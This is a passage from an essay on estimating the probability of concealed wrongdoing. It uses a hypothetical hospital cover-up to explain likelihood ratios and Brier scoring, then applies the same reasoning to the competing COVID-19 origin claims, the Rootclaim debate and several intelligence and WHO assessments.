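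The second question gets closer to the truth by making the search a condition: "If an outside team compares Merrow's figures with the public register of deaths, will it find ten or more missing?" The site cancels the question if no comparison takes place. If the team had a 90 per cent chance of finding missing deaths, Tom's forecast would be about 12 per cent, much closer to 14 than to 6. A small flaw is that officials are more likely to order a comparison if they have heard something incriminating, so the forecast would also reflect the chance that they had. The regulator could remove this flaw by picking groups for comparison by lottery.

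Forecasting sites usually score a forecast by how far it was from the outcome. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. Tom's 6 per cent would score 0.0036 if nothing came out and 0.88 if it did. One question is weak evidence of his judgment, so he should forecast many accusations. If he gives each of 50 hospital groups a 6 per cent chance of exposure within four years, about three should be exposed.

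This makes even a very suspicious person's beliefs testable. If Martin is 90 per cent sure that each of the 50 groups is guilty and accepts the 13 per cent yearly rate, he should expect about 19 exposures. If there are only three, he was badly wrong about how many groups are guilty or how often guilty groups are exposed. But if he says beforehand that the groups' secrecy is perfect, he will forecast no exposures, just like someone who thinks all 50 are innocent, and any scoring rule will give them both the same score.

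### The dispute over the origin of Covid-19

The best-known attempt to do all this with a real secret concerns the origin of the virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The virus may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wildlife. Or it may have escaped by accident from research in the same city, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studies bat coronaviruses. Both are ordinary kinds of event, and either might have left evidence that the Chinese government would want to hide.

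Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that publishes probabilities for disputed questions. *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins* reports that Rootclaim put the probability that the virus escaped by accident during research that alters viruses at 89 per cent. Traders on the prediction market Manifold put a laboratory origin at 72 per cent at the time. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on such conclusions before judges that both sides accepted, and Peter Miller, a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, took the bet. Alexander's account of the debate, Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, reports that Miller was more than 90 per cent sure there had been no leak but expected odds of only about 80 per cent from a fair judge, because he could be right and still be unable to show it.

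The two sides argued for more than 17 hours over three rounds, exchanging slides and written answers beforehand. Both judges decided in favor of an animal origin in early 2024.

Both sides agreed on much of the evidence, including that many of the first known patients had links to the market. To Miller this was an extraordinary coincidence unless the virus came from there. Supporters of a leak reply that the market was a good place for a virus to spread, and that doctors found patients there because they were looking there. The disagreement is almost entirely about how likely a leak was to produce such a cluster. Suppose, with invented figures, that an animal origin had a 1 in 2 chance of producing it. If a leak had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the cluster favours an animal origin by 5,000 to 1, but if a leak had a 1 in 10 chance, it does so by only 5 to 1.

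Supporters of the lab-leak theory of Covid-19 think it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a natural outbreak to begin in Wuhan, near China's leading coronavirus laboratory. A trader on the prediction market Manifold replies that many Chinese cities have an institute or research partner that would have looked just as suspicious afterwards, so the coincidence is smaller than it seems.

Besides the location, the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) supports its case for a leak with a feature of the virus that it describes as not found in nature, researchers at the institute who fell ill in the autumn of 2019, and data that it takes to show a single introduction into humans. The feature is a short stretch of genetic code that helps the virus enter cells. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright made a narrower claim to Congress in 2024, that none of the other 800 or so known SARS-related coronaviruses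 has it. Those who favour an animal origin answer that it is only 12 letters long and that nature could have produced it. On the number of introductions, a 2022 paper by Pekar and colleagues concluded instead that the virus had entered humans at least twice, which is easier to explain with infected animals on sale than with two accidents. The paper's ratio for that conclusion is 4.3, about the same as Tom's ratio for the nurse, and critics dispute the calculation.

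The White House also argues that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. The strength of that argument depends on how good the search was. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* discusses the objection that nobody has found the infected animal, and the counterexample of Ebola, which nobody blames on a laboratory even though its animal source is still uncertain.

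An exchange on Manifold raised the question of whether the lab-leak theory can be tested at all. Several versions of it have failed. For instance, some people argued that part of the virus must be artificial, until researchers found a very similar part in a wild bat virus. A trader who favoured a leak said this proved nothing about the other versions, and compared the situation to a man who holds four cards and claims they are four of a kind. If someone draws a three from the rest of the pack, he can't have four threes, but the draw is no evidence about whether he has four of something else.

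The trader is right about the cards. Any card drawn rules out one version of the claim whether or not the man is lying, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An investigation of the virus is different if it could have found evidence of a leak. Finding the virus's immediate ancestor in samples that the institute collected before the pandemic would have nearly proved a leak, so failing to find it lowers the probability of a leak a little. How much depends on whether outsiders saw the samples that mattered. The other side complains that nobody will state a version of the theory that could be proved wrong. That is a fair criticism of people who change their version after each failure, but the institute's own records could confirm or undermine the theory itself.

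### What the judges' numbers taught Wilf

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blames the loss partly on how the judges handled the numbers. Rootclaim had tried to give the other side's explanations a fair chance and so never used extremely low probabilities, but Miller did. Wilf thinks that when the judges couldn't decide between the two on some point, they took something like an average, which the extreme figure dominated. He is right that averaging can have this effect. If one side offers a ratio of 5 and the other 1/1,000, the usual average for ratios is the square root of their product, about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the second side. Alexander later wrote that Miller had offered his most extreme odds as a joke, and apologised for presenting them badly. Wilf's complaint also doesn't show that the judges were wrong, since they may have found Miller's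 arguments better.

Traders on Manifold treated the debate as evidence, lowering the price for a laboratory origin by 13 points when the recordings came out and by another 12 after Alexander's review. In April 2026 the price was 25 per cent.

### The intelligence assessments

The CIA moved the other way on 25 January 2025, when it announced with "low confidence" that a research-related origin for COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one, though both remained plausible (CBS News carries the statement). Fortune (2025) explains that low confidence suggests deficient, inconclusive or contradictory evidence, and that the change came from reanalysis of existing intelligence, not new evidence. William Burns, the outgoing director, had asked the analysts to make a clear determination, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. His successor, John Ratcliffe,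 released the result two days after taking office.

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had been much more confident. *COVID pandemic likely unleashed by lab mishap* (Jones, 2025) cites German newspaper reports that in 2020 the service put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 per cent. The BND had signs of risky experiments and broken safety rules at the institute, and it kept its assessment from the public. Global News (2025) gives the range as 80 to 90 per cent, so the leaked upper bound is uncertain.

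In June 2025, after more than three years of work, the World Health Organization's advisory group concluded that the weight of available evidence suggested the COVID-19 virus had spilled over from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO (2025) added that all hypotheses had to remain open. China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, or information about the laboratories' work and safety. The group's chair, Marietjie Venter, said that a laboratory leak "could not be investigated or excluded", as TerraDaily reports. One member had resigned that week and three others had asked to have their names removed. In February 2026, 23 of the original 27 members repeated the conclusion in Nature's *COVID’s origins*, again without claiming certainty.

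Each side can say that the other's experts were under pressure. *Written Testimony of James E. Erdman III* (2026) is the sworn account of a CIA officer who had worked on a review of COVID-19's origin for the director of national intelligence. He told a Senate committee that by late 2022 eight of the ten CIA analysts on the question favoured a lab leak, with low confidence. By his account, managers with no scientific expertise changed the text in March 2023 to say that "we may never precisely know" the origin. The CIA called the hearing political theatre and pointed out that it had already judged a leak more likely, according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA whistleblower accuses Fauci of misleading intelligence community on COVID-19 origins* (2026). The intelligence director's office went further in June 2026 with *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which presents both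 the leak and a cover-up as established.

Erdman also testified that in late 2024 senior managers told the analysts to choose between the two origins, and that the change in the assessment did not rest on significant new information. If orders from above are a reason to discount the 2023 wording, they are a stronger reason to discount the 2025 wording. A forecaster who had already weighed the underlying evidence should give either announcement a likelihood ratio close to 1. The forecaster also shouldn't multiply together ratios for the views of the CIA, the FBI and the BND as though each had made a separate discovery, because they may have relied on many of the same reports.

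China's refusal to share data is also weak evidence of a laboratory leak. A government that would be embarrassed by an accident in its laboratory would also be embarrassed by its wildlife markets, and might withhold the records in either case. The refusal does make any search less likely to find the answer, so the lack of proof from the laboratory is only weak evidence against a leak, as is the lack of an infected animal against a market origin.

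Serious estimates of the probability that Covid-19 came from a laboratory run from under 10 to about 95 per cent. Seeing the data that WHO asked for would help narrow the range, and both sides could say now what they expect it to contain.

### Are invented numbers worse than none?

Tom made up the 4 for the nurse's complaint. He has no collection of complaints to count, and a reader can reasonably object that "14 per cent" sounds like a measurement when it is guesses multiplied together. The Rootclaim debate strengthens the objection, because two well-prepared sides did the calculation on the same evidence and got vastly different odds.

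Some of this is right. Each guess adds its own error, and errors in the same direction compound. A long list of weak items can also easily hide a prejudice, because few people would dispute a single ratio of 1.3, but twenty of them multiply to about 190. Tom should therefore use few items, merge those that share a cause, and report his range of 1 to 52 per cent along with the 14 per cent.

He should also limit any extreme ratio by the chance that his reasoning is wrong. Suppose he thinks a finding is a thousand times less probable if Merrow is guilty than if it is innocent, but admits a 5 per cent chance that he is mistaken and the finding is equally probable either way. The ratio is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.05, so the odds the finding gives in favour of innocence fall from a thousand to one to about twenty to one. An allowance like this would have brought both sides of most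 Covid arguments closer together.

A forecaster who refuses to give numbers is still guessing. "Low confidence" that a leak is "more likely" could mean 51 per cent or 70, and readers of the CIA's statement can't tell which. If Ines says only that Merrow "probably" did it and Tom says it "may well have", they can't find out whether they disagree about the nurse, the inquiry or hospitals in general. With numbers, they can see that they differ about whether the inspectors opened the wards' own records, and they can go and ask. The numbers are guesses about particular things that somebody could look up, and forecasts with dates can eventually be scored.

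Sometimes the range is so wide that the estimate can only help decide what to check next. Merrow's range of 1 to 52 per cent doesn't justify naming the two managers in public, but it does justify comparing the group's figures with the register of deaths. That comparison takes little effort and would substantially raise or lower Tom's estimate.

### Checks on anyone's estimate

The quickest check is to try the same argument on a different accusation. If "they would hide it, wouldn't they?" is enough to protect the charge against Merrow, it would also protect a claim that a rival hospital group paid the nurse to invent her complaint, just as it protected both stories about the reservoir. The check also works for theories about Covid-19. "China is hiding the evidence" protects both the theory of a leak and the theory that wildlife traders started the pandemic, and "officials leaned on the analysts"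 undermines the assessment a reader likes as much as the one the reader dislikes.

It also helps to estimate two probabilities, one that the misconduct happened and one that somebody will have shown it by a stated date. A person who is 90 per cent sure it happened but sees almost no chance of exposure within twenty years is making a strong claim about how well the culprits hide things, and should have evidence for that claim besides the lack of disclosures.

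Readers of other people's forecasts should find out what settles the question. A 1 per cent forecast on Metaculus may be about what a committee will announce, and a price on Manifold may depend on a proof that never comes. In Metaculus' *Will the Manifold market…* (2025), forecasters predicted the price of the Manifold market in the last week of 2025, rather than anything about the virus or an official finding. Metaculus annulled the question.

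Finally, a forecaster can ask how much of an estimate would survive the best search anyone could carry out. For Tom, about 1 point in 14 would. If nearly all of someone's estimate would survive, no inquiry, leak or court case could have changed it much, and it came from what they believed before they saw the evidence.
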